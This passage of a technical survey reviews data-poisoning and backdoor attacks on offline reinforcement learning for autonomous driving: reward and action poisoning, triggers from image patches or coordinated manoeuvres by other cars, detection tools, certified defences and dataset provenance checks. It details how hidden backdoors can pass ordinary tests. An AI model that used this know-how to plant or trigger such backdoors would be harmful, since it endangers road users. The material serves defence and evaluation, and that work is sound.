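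Their reasoning uses the coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between how often a policy does something and how often the log contains it. They show that this ratio can reach Cˡ over a sequence of l steps. If C is 2, the ratio can reach 32 over five steps, and the upper limit on the critic's error grows by the same factor. The actual error may be far smaller.

In the main tests, the attacker altered 1 per cent of the records by up to 5 per cent. Three of the four datasets came from simulated walking, hopping and running robots. The fourth came from a lane-driving task in the CARLA simulator and had 100,000 records, with camera images as input. The average return across the four tasks fell by 83 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 90 per cent applies when the attacker first trains a network on clean data and uses the network's internal features to choose which sequences to alter.

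The driving task suffered less than the robots, with average falls of 68 per cent without the network and 85 per cent with it.

| Method, CARLA lane task | Clean log | Poisoned, without the network | Poisoned, with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 191 | 61 | 30 |
| BEAR | 89 | 26 | 11 |
| BCQ | 466 | 153 | 72 |
| Cloning | 384 | 128 | 70 |

Behavior cloning's score fell about as much as the scores of methods that use a critic, so the harm does not depend on wrong Q-values. The choice of method still mattered a great deal, since BCQ scored higher when trained on the log poisoned without the network than BEAR did when trained on the clean log. The task rewards fast, smooth progress, and the study does not report crash rates.

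The 5 per cent limit allows large relative changes to the smaller numbers in the state, because every number may change by up to 5 per cent of the largest one. If a car is closing at 5 metres per second on a lorry 40 metres ahead, and 40 is the largest number in the state, each number may change by up to 2. The attacker could therefore change the closing speed from 5 to 3 metres per second, unless the developer had rescaled the inputs.

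Even so, the damage to behaviour cloning is surprisingly large. On the hopping robot, the cloned policy's return fell from 3,450 to 384, although 99 per cent of its training records were untouched. Zhou and colleagues list only one random seed for each simulator, so the result needs independent replication.

The attack also worked with limited access. When the attacker could see and alter only a randomly chosen 1 per cent of the walking robot's data, CQL's return fell by 70 per cent, compared with 86 per cent under full access. With changes limited to 5 per cent, limited access therefore kept about 81 per cent of the attack's effect. The 86 per cent given in the paper for this share matches a setting that allows changes of up to 25 per cent.

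Deleting the rare sequences did less damage than disguising them, probably because disguised sequences also distort the data on the common behaviour they are disguised as. A coverage audit of the poisoned log would show that it contains few turns, but not that someone had removed others. To detect the removal, the developer would need an independent copy of the log or a comparable one from another source.

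Zhou and colleagues also tried the anomaly detector GradCon on data with 5 per cent poisoning. Its F1 score, which combines the share of altered records it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was only 12.5 per cent. Other detectors might still find the changes. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding synthetic data in sparse areas, checking whether sequences are plausible and penalising uncertainty over whole sequences, but they did not test these defences.

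### Concentrating changes on influential records

A critic learns most from records where its estimate is furthest from the Bellman target. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) therefore divides an attacker's limited perturbation budget unevenly, making larger changes to records where this error is larger.

They tested seven budgets on the walking robot. Each budget sets the share of records changed and the size of the change, and the product of the two is about 0.005. The table gives returns for the most damaging budget. "Directed" changes are calculated to increase the critic's error.

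| Method | Clean | Random noise | Directed, random records | Directed, influential records | Larger changes to more influential records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Random noise barely affects IQL and lowers CQL's return by about 15 per cent. A developer who tests robustness only with random errors would badly underestimate what an attacker can do. Most of an attack's extra damage comes from directing the changes and choosing influential records. Varying the size of the changes adds comparatively little.

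IQL lost about a third of its return, while the other methods lost more than four-fifths. This fits the earlier finding that IQL resists corruption, although IQL also had the lowest score on clean data.

The evidence in Qiu and colleagues' technical report is thin. The report describes tests on three robots but gives results for only one. It claims that its changes to the data evade detection but doesn't report a detection test. It also states that varying the size of the changes did the most damage in every configuration, but for CQL at one budget, equal changes to influential records did more damage than varied ones (859 against 924).

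None of these tests involved driving. The records with large Bellman errors in a driving log are likely to include real emergencies, so deleting them all is not a safe defence.

### Attacking without the rewards or the training method

Fleets record many driving logs without rewards. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can still find the important actions in such logs. The attacker uses a small set of expert data to train a network that scores how expert-like each action is, then estimates how much each action contributes to the trajectory's total score and replaces the actions that contribute most.

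He and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated robots, with two training methods for each. Across the six combinations, the average score fell from 100.2 to 23.8. When the attacker used the real rewards to choose actions, the score was almost the same, 25.1, so hiding the rewards offers little protection. Even replacing randomly chosen actions cut the score to 41.4. He and colleagues do not report what share of the actions the attacker altered, so their results cannot be compared with those of the 1 per cent attack.

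*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) studies an attacker who has the whole dataset and can change its rewards, but does not know which training method the developer will use. The attack makes good policies in the data look bad and bad ones look good. In every test, the attacker worked out the changes using a different training method from the developer's.

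The budget was large, equal to the total change from reversing the sign of a random 30 per cent of the rewards. Reversing a reward's sign changes it by twice its absolute value, so the budget was about 60 per cent of the sum of all the rewards' absolute values.

| Robot data and training method | Clean | 30% of rewards reversed at random | Xu and colleagues' attack | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
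| HalfCheetah, medium and expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The total score across the six rows fell by 32 per cent under the attack and by 15 per cent under random reversal. Two attacks adapted from online learning each did more damage in one row, so no single attack gives a reliable worst case. These tests also involved no driving.

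### How conservative training can help or harm

False rewards cannot easily teach a conservative policy to tailgate if no recorded driver tailgated, as the earlier example of the reversed danger penalty showed. Suppose instead that a log contains careful drivers with an average return of 80 and tailgaters with an average of 50. To make a conservative policy tailgate, the attacker has to change the rewards enough to make tailgating appear better by closing the gap of 30, plus any margin by which the method may miss the best policy.

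The same restriction makes the method predictable. Xu and colleagues assume that any effective offline method will choose a policy that looks nearly the best among those the data supports. An attacker can therefore find a bad policy within the data and make it look best, without knowing which method will be used.

Their results fit this account. The Walker2d "medium" data came from a single policy of middling skill, and CQL still scored 67.7 on it when the sign of every reward was flipped. The "replay" data contains everything a policy did while it was learning, including its early failures. On the two replay datasets where IQL and CQL had scored above 80 with the original rewards, both scored about zero with the flipped ones.

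An attack can also exploit conservatism by reducing coverage. If someone disguises most of the left turns in a log, a conservative method avoids turning left because the log appears to contain few examples of it. In the CARLA task, the attack without the network reduced the return of the three conservative methods by 67 to 71 per cent and that of cloning by 67 per cent.

Varied driving data can include bad examples that an attacker can promote with false rewards, but it also means the attacker must disguise more records to remove a manoeuvre from the log.

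### When reward poisoning is impossible

Some problems resist reward poisoning whatever the learner does. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a linear Markov decision process is one of them. In these models, a list of numbers called features describes each situation and action. The reward and the probability of each next situation are linear in those features, so the Q-values are too.

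The attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular target policy. The test checks whether false rewards can make the target policy's action better than every alternative in each situation that policy visits, without changing the policy's own rewards. It calculates ε*, the largest margin the false rewards can achieve while the reward weights stay within a fixed limit. The attack is feasible only if ε* is above zero.

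Suppose the car can brake at 1, 2 or 3 metres per second squared, and the features for 2 lie exactly halfway between those for 1 and 3. The Q-value for 2 must then be the average of the other two. If they are 4 and 10, it is 7, and no choice of rewards can raise it above both. An attacker therefore cannot make the car always brake at 2 by changing the rewards, but might be able to make it always brake at 1 with small changes.

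In this analysis, the learner gathers data online over many episodes while the attacker changes rewards. An attack is "feasible" if the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The result does not carry over directly to a fixed log, which an attacker can edit before training starts. It also concerns one target policy, whereas an attacker who only wants worse driving can choose among many. Finally, a neural network can often assign a value to the middle braking rate separately from the other two, which would remove the protection.

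Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on learned linear approximations of a running robot, a car climbing a hill and a pendulum. The attacker imposed the target policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases where ε* was positive, and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of cases where it was not. The approximation varied between training runs, so the same task could test as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear task.

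### Guarantees from corruption-robust theory

Corruption-robust theory limits how far a learned policy can fall short of the best possible one when a given amount of the data has been altered, whoever altered it. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zhang and colleagues proved a guarantee of this kind for linear models, using modified versions of a method that fits Q-values by least squares. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in such models, protecting offline learning is strictly harder than protecting online learning.

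These guarantees assume that the log adequately covers what the policy does. In Yang and colleagues' limit for IQL, given earlier, the possible loss grows with both the total corruption ζ and M, which measures how poor that coverage is. An attack that removes rare manoeuvres from the log directly undermines this assumption.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.95, the limit on the loss for a log of N records is 800 × √(Mζ ÷ N), while the return cannot exceed 20. Suppose M is 1 and each altered record adds 1 to ζ. If an attacker alters 1 per cent of the records, the limit is 800 × √0.01 = 80, which is uninformative because it is four times the largest possible return. The limit drops below 20 only if the attacker alters fewer than about six records in 10,000, or about one in 80,000 if M is 50.

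Liu and colleagues make the related criticism that such bounds compare the policy with an optimal one that nobody has, so a developer cannot use them to predict how well a particular trained policy will perform.

### COPA's vote among separately trained policies

COPA provides a certificate, a limit that a program can calculate for a particular policy. It splits the trajectories into separate parts and trains one policy on each. As the car drives, the policies vote, and it takes the action with the most votes. Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it can change only one vote.

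Suppose that 32 of 50 policies choose braking. In the worst case, the other 18 all choose the same alternative, such as holding speed. Each change to the data can move one vote from braking to holding speed. After six changes, braking still wins by 26 to 24. After seven, the vote is tied at 25 each, and a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the action.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes. COPA assigns each trajectory to a part according to its contents, so the replacement may go into a different part from the original, which changes both parts. Six changes therefore cover six added or removed trajectories, but only three replaced ones. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, these are 0.06 per cent and 0.03 per cent respectively.

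The certificate also applies when the developer's log may already contain up to six such changes. In that case, a vote of 32 to 18 shows that the clean log would also have led to braking, but not that braking is the right action.

Splitting the data into more parts lets the vote withstand more changes, but each policy then learns from less data. A unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand 24 changes before a tie becomes possible. Withstanding 100 changes, or 1 per cent of the 10,000 trajectories, would take more than 200 parts with an average of fewer than 50 trajectories each. Splitting can also leave many policies with no examples of rare manoeuvres. If a log contains ten recordings of left turns across traffic, at least 40 of the 50 policies train without an example, and they may agree on a wrong action.

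COPA can also add up votes over several recent steps. Suppose braking leads by 32 to 18 now, and led by 40 to 10, 42 to 8 and 44 to 6 in the three previous steps. The totals are 158 and 42, a lead of 116. One altered policy can narrow that lead by at most 8, so braking can withstand at least 14 altered policies, compared with six if only the current votes count. But old votes may delay a reaction to a hazard that has just appeared.

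Wu and colleagues tested these certificates on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on Highway, a simulated driving task. They used DQN and two methods that learn the whole distribution of returns, QR-DQN and C51, none of which is designed to be conservative. Policies tolerated the most poisoning on Freeway, where the best action changes little from one step to the next and adding up votes over time helped. For single actions, they tolerated less on Highway and the least on Breakout. On both of these tasks, voting on the current step alone often worked better. C51 did substantially better than the other two methods on Highway.

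### Certifying the return of a whole drive

A stable action at one moment does not guarantee a good drive, so COPA also calculates a lower limit on the return. For a given number of changes, it works out which actions could win each vote, follows every sequence of events those actions could lead to, and takes the lowest return. If two actions could win at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million sequences to follow. The calculation also assumes that the starting point is fixed and that the same action always has the same result. The second assumption is unrealistic on a road with other drivers.

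Liu and colleagues' later defence, called MuCD, drops this requirement and also allows continuous actions, such as braking rates. It draws on differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any one record can influence a result. Training adds calibrated noise to the updates, so that a limited number of changes to the data can shift the range of likely policies only slightly. If returns lie between 0 and b, one version of the guarantee is

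return after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (return without poisoning − bδ)

Here ε and δ measure how far the permitted changes can shift the outcome of training, and both returns are averages over randomness in training and the environment. If the clean return is 80, b is 100, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.01, the poisoned return is at least 0.607 × 79 = 47.9. If ε is 2, the guaranteed return drops to 10.7. More noise lowers ε, but it can also worsen a policy trained on clean data.

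The method can certify against altered records or altered trajectories, depending on how noise is added during training. A developer has to check which of the two a certificate covers, because a small share of altered records may be spread over most of the trajectories.

Liu and colleagues' main improvement over COPA is in how much poisoning a guarantee can cover. They report that their method guarantees at least half the original performance with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned. They give COPA's figure as 0.008 per cent, which would be eight trajectories in 100,000.

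In driving, it matters how a loss in return is spread across drives, and a guarantee on the average return does not cover this. If the average falls from 80 to 48, every drive could be somewhat worse, or six drives in ten could be as good as before while the other four earn nothing because the car crashes at the start.

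## Backdoors set off by a chosen trigger

A poisoned policy can drive well in every ordinary test and still crash when an attacker wants it to. Its training data pairs a rare signal, called the trigger, with a dangerous action, and the policy's hidden response to the trigger is called a backdoor. The trigger might be a mark in the camera image or an unusual manoeuvre by nearby cars. For example, a car that normally brakes behind a lorry might accelerate when the trigger is present.

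The average return barely reflects the danger of a backdoor whose trigger is rare. If a drive normally earns 80, but earns 0 in the one drive in 10,000 where the trigger appears, the average return is 79.992.

### How one policy learns two behaviours

Suppose a log contains 10,000 records of a short gap behind a lorry. In 9,000 of them, the trigger is absent and the driver brakes. In the other 1,000, which an attacker has altered, the trigger is present and the recorded action is acceleration. A network that ignores the trigger gets at least 1,000 records wrong, while a network that uses it can fit all 10,000. Training therefore favours the network that uses the trigger.

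This resembles causal confusion, except that the attacker put the misleading cue in the data and can make it appear later.

An attack on overall performance has to outweigh unaltered records of the same situations. A backdoor has less to outweigh, because few or no unaltered records contain the trigger. Even if ten of them showed braking with the trigger present, the altered records would outnumber them 100 to one.

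### Why conservative training accepts the poisoned examples

A conservative method checks each action against the log, which includes the poisoned examples. When the trigger is present, the harmful action may be the only one with any support in the log.

CQL's penalty can then help the attacker, because the harmful action is the logged one. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 10 to braking and 8 to accelerating in the short gap with the trigger, where every record shows acceleration. With α and the step size both at 1, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes the value of braking to 9.12 and that of accelerating to 8.88. A second step changes them to 8.56 and 9.44, so the policy accelerates. These steps leave out the attacker's false reward, which raises the value of accelerating further.

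Other methods have the same weakness. BCQ's generator imitates the logged actions, so it proposes acceleration when the trigger is present. The critics in an ensemble give similar value estimates because they all learned from the same 1,000 false records. A cloned policy copies the acceleration without using the rewards.

Recomputing the rewards from the recorded positions, which repairs simple reward poisoning, may not remove a backdoor either. If every record with the trigger shows acceleration, Q and V are about equal for those records, so IQL gives each one a weight of about exp(0) = 1. The policy can then learn to accelerate when the trigger appears, even though the corrected reward for doing so is low.

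Conservatism still gives some protection when the network barely distinguishes the situation with the trigger from the ordinary one, because the 9,000 braking records then dominate and acceleration looks poorly supported. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *CS-GBA* that CQL suppresses crude attacks for this kind of reason but accepts harmful actions close enough to the logged ones.

### BAFFLE on three robots and a driving task

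In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran an early, broad test of backdoors in offline datasets. They altered 10 per cent of the records for three simulated robots and for CARLA's lane-driving task, then trained policies with nine methods: cloning, BCQ, BEAR, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC, PLAS, AWAC (which copies logged actions with more weight on the better ones) and SAC (an online method applied to fixed data). The attacker needed access to the dataset but not to the training program.

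Without the trigger, the poisoning lowered performance by an average of 3.4 per cent across the four tasks. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps of a 1,000-step robot run, performance fell by 63.2 per cent on the hopping robot, 53.9 per cent on the running robot and 64.7 per cent on the walking robot.

Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to policies trained on clean data, to rule out that it disrupted any policy, poisoned or not. When the trigger appeared once every 20 steps, clean policies lost 3.3 per cent of their performance and poisoned ones lost 27.4 per cent.

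In the driving task, the trigger was a white patch covering less than 1 per cent of the camera image. The average loss was 47.4 per cent, but the results varied by method.

| Method, CARLA lane task | Return without the trigger | Return with a 20-step trigger | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 379 | 9.1% |
| CQL | 419 | 216 | 36.1% |
| Cloning | 400 | 207 | 35.5% |
| BCQ | 221 | 23 | 54.4% |
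| TD3+BC | 49 | −18 | 32.3% |
| AWAC | 31 | −54 | 48.9% |
| BEAR | 22 | −65 | 52.7% |
| SAC | −16 | −135 | 94.0% |
| PLAS | −34 | −104 | 64.2% |

The percentages use a scale that runs from −143, the return of a policy trained to drive badly, to 440, the return of the best clean policy. Five of the nine policies scored below 50 even without the trigger, so they could hardly drive. The other four lost about 34 per cent on average. IQL lost little here, but it lost between 59 and 80 per cent on the robots, so this one result is weak evidence that IQL resists backdoors.

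An average drive in this task lasts about 200 steps, so the trigger was present for roughly a tenth of it. Spreading a similar number of trigger steps evenly over the drive caused a loss of only 20.1 per cent. A car can probably recover from one wrong action more easily than from 20 in a row.

Gong and colleagues continued training each policy on clean data for a tenth of the original training time, but this did little to weaken the backdoors. Performance with the trigger present rose by 1.2 per cent on the driving task and changed by between −0.9 and 8.1 per cent on the robot tasks. This is probably because clean data contains no examples of the right action when the trigger is present.

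The paper concludes that common detection tools perform poorly against the attack. This is true of the robots but too general for driving, where one tool worked well with some policies. That tool, activation clustering, passes the training records through the trained network, sorts the network's internal responses into two groups and flags the smaller group if it is small enough. On the driving data, its F1 score was 1.00 with the CQL policy, 0.94 with IQL and 0.92 with TD3+BC, but zero with BCQ, BEAR and AWAC. All nine policies learned from the same poisoned log, so a developer could train a CQL policy just to screen the data, even if another method will drive the car. However, the white patch contrasts strongly with the pixels around it, and a less conspicuous trigger might not produce such distinct groups. Another tool, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished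 policy, and it succeeded for one of the nine driving policies.

The patch also stayed in one place in the corner of the image, whereas a real roadside sign grows and moves across the image as the car approaches. The experiment therefore shows that the policy can learn a backdoor, but not that an attacker could trigger it from the roadside.

### Smaller amounts of poison

Zhao and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5 per cent by concentrating on influential records. They tested CQL, IQL and BCQ on the same three kinds of robot and did not include a driving task. The table gives the returns for the walking robot.

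| When the trigger appears | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3,430 | 1,429 | 2,035 |
| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 1,061 | 1,518 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 877 | 1,078 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 141 | 372 |
| For 20 steps in a row | 1,791 | 829 | 1,169 |

All three conservative methods learned the backdoor, but the damage depended on how often the trigger appeared. CQL lost 87 per cent of its return when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, but only 8 per cent when it appeared every 20 steps. A compromised policy could therefore look nearly safe in a test with occasional triggers. At the 10-step interval, CQL's return fell by 39 per cent on the running robot and by 98 per cent on the hopping robot.

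Heavier poisoning was easier to notice. When Zhao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10 per cent, CQL's return on the walking robot fell from 3,430 to 2,382 even without the trigger. A developer would need a trustworthy result to compare this with to recognise it as a loss. The technical report includes no test of a separate defence, and its tables give averages without any measure of spread.

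An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying any actions or rewards. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a car-racing game in which a policy sees an image and chooses to accelerate, brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. They marked a small share of the images in which the demonstrator had correctly accelerated, and left every recorded action unchanged. The cloned policy learned to associate the mark with acceleration.

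The marked images made up 2.31 per cent of the dataset. Over ten training runs, the poisoned policies had an average reward of 839 when the mark was absent, almost the same as the 841 for policies trained on clean data. When the mark was present, the poisoned policies chose to accelerate in about 96 per cent of images, compared with 31 per cent for the clean ones. In another set of runs, the rate was close to 100 per cent.

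Unwanted acceleration does little harm on a straight road but a lot in a sharp bend. The reward fell only from 833 to 795 when the mark appeared at 100 randomly chosen steps, but averaged −4,732 when it appeared at moments that clearly called for another action. Triggering a backdoor at random times can therefore hide how dangerous it is, as sparse triggers did on the walking robot. The game has no traffic and only five actions, so these results may not carry over to a road vehicle.

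### Other cars' manoeuvres as the trigger

An attacker on the road cannot normally edit the car's camera images, and a printed mark looks different from each distance and angle. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the movements of other cars as triggers. The attacker poisons the log before training and later drives near the victim in the trigger pattern.

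They tested three patterns in the MetaDrive simulator, each with two attacking cars:

- both cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side
- one car passes on one side while the other overtakes
- one car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while the other overtakes.

The victim suddenly turns left or brakes. A test counts as a mission failure if the car does not reach its destination. The stated poisoning rate was 10 per cent, and each result is an average over 100 test trajectories.

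Most of the tests used COptiDICE, an offline method that, like DiDrive, estimates how often an improved policy would use each logged record. In the easy task, the trigger was two cars passing together and the response was a left turn. The poisoned policy scored 368 without the trigger and 8 with it, and mission failures rose from 0 to 100 per cent. A policy trained on clean data scored 388, so a developer would have seen a drop of only 5 per cent in ordinary tests.

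The other two patterns also worked, raising failures to 100 per cent with the overtaking pattern and 90 per cent with the one that includes braking. The table compares training methods on the easy task. "Safe cloning" copies only trajectories with a low recorded safety cost, and CDT is a transformer that works towards a reward target within a cost limit, as FUSION does.

| Method | Reward, clean log | Reward, poisoned log, no trigger | Reward with the trigger | Failures without the trigger | Failures with the trigger |
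|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 388 | 368 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| BCQ | 391 | 391 | 132 | 0% | 69% |
| CDT | 290 | 292 | 145 | 15% | 73% |
| Cloning | 211 | 95 | 50 | 33% | 90% |
| Safe cloning | 216 | 97 | 51 | 35% | 92% |

The backdoor was well hidden in the first three methods but not in the two cloned policies, which lost more than half their reward before any trigger appeared. Safe cloning gave no protection because the poisoned trajectories had low recorded costs and so passed its filter. Deleting dangerous-looking drives from a log would presumably fail for the same reason.

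Zero failures in 100 test trajectories is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. BCQ's 69 per cent has a margin of about nine percentage points either way. These margins don't include variation between training runs. The results for the medium and hard tasks are also swapped between some of the paper's tables, so the easy task is the safest to compare.

The attacker has to supply about twice the stated 10 per cent of the data, because Chen and colleagues also added an equal number of trajectories with similar traffic in which the victim drives correctly. These extra trajectories teach the policy not to react to near matches. In easy tests where traffic only resembled the simultaneous pass, adding them cut the policy's failure rate from 100 per cent to zero.

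Chen and colleagues tried to make the backdoor respond only to cars passing at 60 miles per hour, but it responded to speeds from 25 to 80.

Ordinary traffic might therefore set off the backdoor by accident. In a sample of the NGSIM recordings, simultaneous passes on both sides made up 0.13 per cent of passing events. At that rate, a fleet passed 100,000 times a day would meet the pattern about 130 times a day. This is a rough estimate, because the sample is small and the recordings date from 2005 and 2006. Still, a widely deployed policy with this backdoor could cause unexplained crashes before the attacker used it.

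MetaDrive also made the attack easier than it would be on a road. The policy received 259 numbers calculated by the simulator, including the car's speed, directions to the next waypoints and distances to surrounding objects, so it did not have to find vehicles in camera images or raw laser scans. A real tracker can lose one of the attacking cars behind a lorry or misjudge its position, and the policy might then miss the pattern. The attack remained effective in simulated fog and rain, but Chen and colleagues simulated fog by setting 5 per cent of the distance readings to zero, and they did no physical test.

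### Smoothing and noisy training

Chen and colleagues tried two defences that don't require knowing the trigger. Smoothing averages the logged actions over neighbouring steps, which weakens a sudden poisoned action. DP-SGD limits gradient size and, like MuCD, adds noise during training.

| Easy task, with the trigger | Failures, sudden braking | Reward, sudden braking | Failures, left turn | Reward, left turn |
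|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 35 | 100% | 7 |
| Smoothing | 21% | 319 | 100% | 67 |
| DP-SGD | 100% | 36 | 100% | 15 |

Smoothing removed most of the failures caused by sudden braking, and on the two harder tasks it cut them to 24 and 31 per cent. It prevented none of the failures caused by the left turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing fails against turns because a turn combines steering with a change of speed, but they do not test this.

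The comparison covers only drives with the trigger present, so it does not show how smoothing affects ordinary driving. Smoothing also weakens unpoisoned records of emergency braking, as it does when a developer uses it to clean noisy logs.

DP-SGD allowed the car to travel only slightly further before it failed. According to Chen and colleagues, it helped so little because the poisoned records did not produce unusually large gradients. The amount of poison probably mattered too. Limiting each record's influence protects against a few bad records, but here a tenth of the data reinforced the same response, which is more than the 7 per cent covered by even the most generous certificate described earlier.

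### Checking where the data came from

If training cannot reliably remove a backdoor, the developer has to keep poisoned records out of the log. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker at an outside annotation company. This is realistic because public driving datasets have relied on outside labellers. nuScenes and PandaSet credit Scale AI with labelling, and BDD100K used the crowdworking service Amazon Mechanical Turk.

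The way the attacks alter data indicates what each of the following checks could find, but the studies did not measure how well the checks work against these attacks.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Trajectories with no known origin and edits that nobody can account for | False data from an approved source |
| File hash | Any change after someone computed the hash | Any change before that |
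| Supplier separation | One supplier's driving that conflicts with everyone else's | Poisoned records with correct actions |
| Relabelling a sample | Labels that do not match the recording | Changes to the recording itself |
| Dataset auditing | A policy trained on a particular dataset | Whether the dataset contains poison |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so changing one braking rate in the file changes the hash. Gong and colleagues recommend that dataset owners publish the hash so that users can confirm they have the original. But if a contractor alters the log before the owner computes the hash, the altered log will pass every later check. The hash also has to reach the user by a separate route from the file, because an attacker who can replace both can make them match.

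In *dataRLsec*, Pandian and Kshetri (2026) propose a defence that shows how easily a developer can overlook this limit. Before training, their procedure checks a small trusted dataset against a stored hash. If no hash exists, it computes one from the current data and saves it as the reference, so any earlier tampering becomes part of the approved version. The written description also has training stop when the check succeeds, which is presumably a mistake.

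Legitimate cleaning also changes a log's hash, so a provenance record lists who recorded each drive, who changed the log, what program they used, and the hashes before and after. Another person can then rerun the program on the original file and check whether the output matches the hash recorded after the change.

Hashes are more useful if the developer separates recordings from labels. The fleet operator can hash the raw recordings, send copies to the annotation company and accept only labels in return. The company then cannot insert whole trajectories or mark the images, as was done in Kalra and colleagues' experiment. It can still change another car's position in the labels. Hashing also doesn't detect a manoeuvre that an attacker stages in front of the recording vehicle, because the resulting file is genuine and has a valid history.

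Supplier separation means keeping each supplier's data identifiable throughout training. A developer with ten suppliers can train a policy on data from nine of them and compare its choices with the actions in the tenth supplier's log. A cluster of sudden left turns on clear roads would stand out. Differences can also have innocent causes, such as a supplier driving in another city. This check would not expose marked images with correct actions, because the other suppliers' drivers would have accelerated there too. Separation still limits the damage if each supplier provides only a small share of the log.

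In relabelling, a second company labels a random sample of the original recordings without seeing the first company's labels. If 10 per cent of trajectories carry false labels, a sample of 50 has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. If 1 per cent do, the chance falls to 39.5 per cent, and the developer needs a sample of about 300 to raise it to 95 per cent. The second company must also recognise the false labels. Relabelling the actions in Kalra and colleagues' data would reveal no errors, because the actions were right, though a person looking at the images might notice the mark.

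The check described earlier for action poisoning, which compares actions with the car's recorded movement, might also expose the records in which Chen and colleagues replace the victim's action. They do not test this, and the check would not work if the attacker had made the car perform the manoeuvre.

Pandian and Kshetri combine their hash check with weighted cloning. As in Steier's test, a classifier sets the weights, giving more to drives that resemble trusted ones. This needs a clean and representative reference set of trusted drives, which a developer may not have. A genuine emergency could receive a low weight because the reference set contains nothing like it, while a poisoned drive that looks normal except for one brief action could keep nearly its full weight. Pandian and Kshetri report no test with a trigger or a driving task.

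### Tracing policies trained on poisoned data

After finding that a dataset is poisoned, a developer needs to know which existing policies were trained on it. Complete training records would show this, but a policy bought from another company may come without them.

*ORL-AUDITOR*, by Du, Chen and colleagues, tests whether a suspect policy was trained on a particular dataset. The auditor trains a critic and several comparison policies on that dataset. The critic then estimates the total future reward of the actions the suspect policy chooses in situations from the dataset. If these estimates fall within the range produced by the comparison policies, the auditor concludes that the suspect policy learned from the same data. The auditor needs the full dataset and must be able to query the suspect policy, but does not need access to its internals.

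Du and colleagues designed their test to catch unlicensed use of datasets. They report accuracy above 95 per cent and a false positive rate below 2.88 per cent, across four training methods and three tasks. Even a rate that low matters when few policies used the data. If two out of 100 did, the test could also flag nearly three that did not. A positive result does not show whether the data contained a backdoor or whether the policy learned it.

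If a policy has learned from poisoned records, removing those records and retraining from scratch is safer than fine-tuning the policy on clean data. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it left the backdoor almost intact in Gong and colleagues' driving task.

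## Testing the trained policy

A developer can test a policy in stages, starting with recordings and moving to a real vehicle only if the cheaper tests reveal no serious fault. A policy that passes one stage still needs the next, because each stage detects different faults.

| Test, in order | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out logs | Poor copying, missing inputs and large errors on unseen roads | The results of the policy's own mistakes |
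| Off-policy evaluation | A low expected return, if the log contains similar actions | Actions outside the log, and most effects over long drives |
| Simulation with replayed traffic | Drift, lane departures and collisions with fixed objects | How other drivers would respond |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | Hesitation, failed merges and conflicts that the car causes | Behaviour that the simulated drivers never show |
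| Shifted conditions | Sensitivity to place, weather, traffic and sensor faults | Changes that nobody thought to simulate |
| Closed track | Faults in braking, steering, sensing and computing on the real vehicle | Rare events and the variety of public traffic |

### Splitting the logs by place and time

Held-out logs are recordings that the developer keeps out of training. If the developer assigns individual snapshots to the training and test sets at random, moments a tenth of a second apart end up in both, and a policy can score well by memorising. Each drive should therefore go entirely into one set.

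The developer also needs one test set from an unseen district, to check whether the policy depends on particular roads, and another from a later period, to check whether it copes with roadworks, new vehicle types or a changed sensor. If the only test set differs from the training data in both district and period, either difference could explain a poor score.

The final test set should play no part in choosing the policy. Suppose 20 versions all have a true collision rate of 4.1 per cent, and each runs in its own 1,000 random scenarios. The luckiest version will appear to collide in only about 2.9 per cent of them. Testing the chosen version on fresh scenarios removes the effect of that luck.

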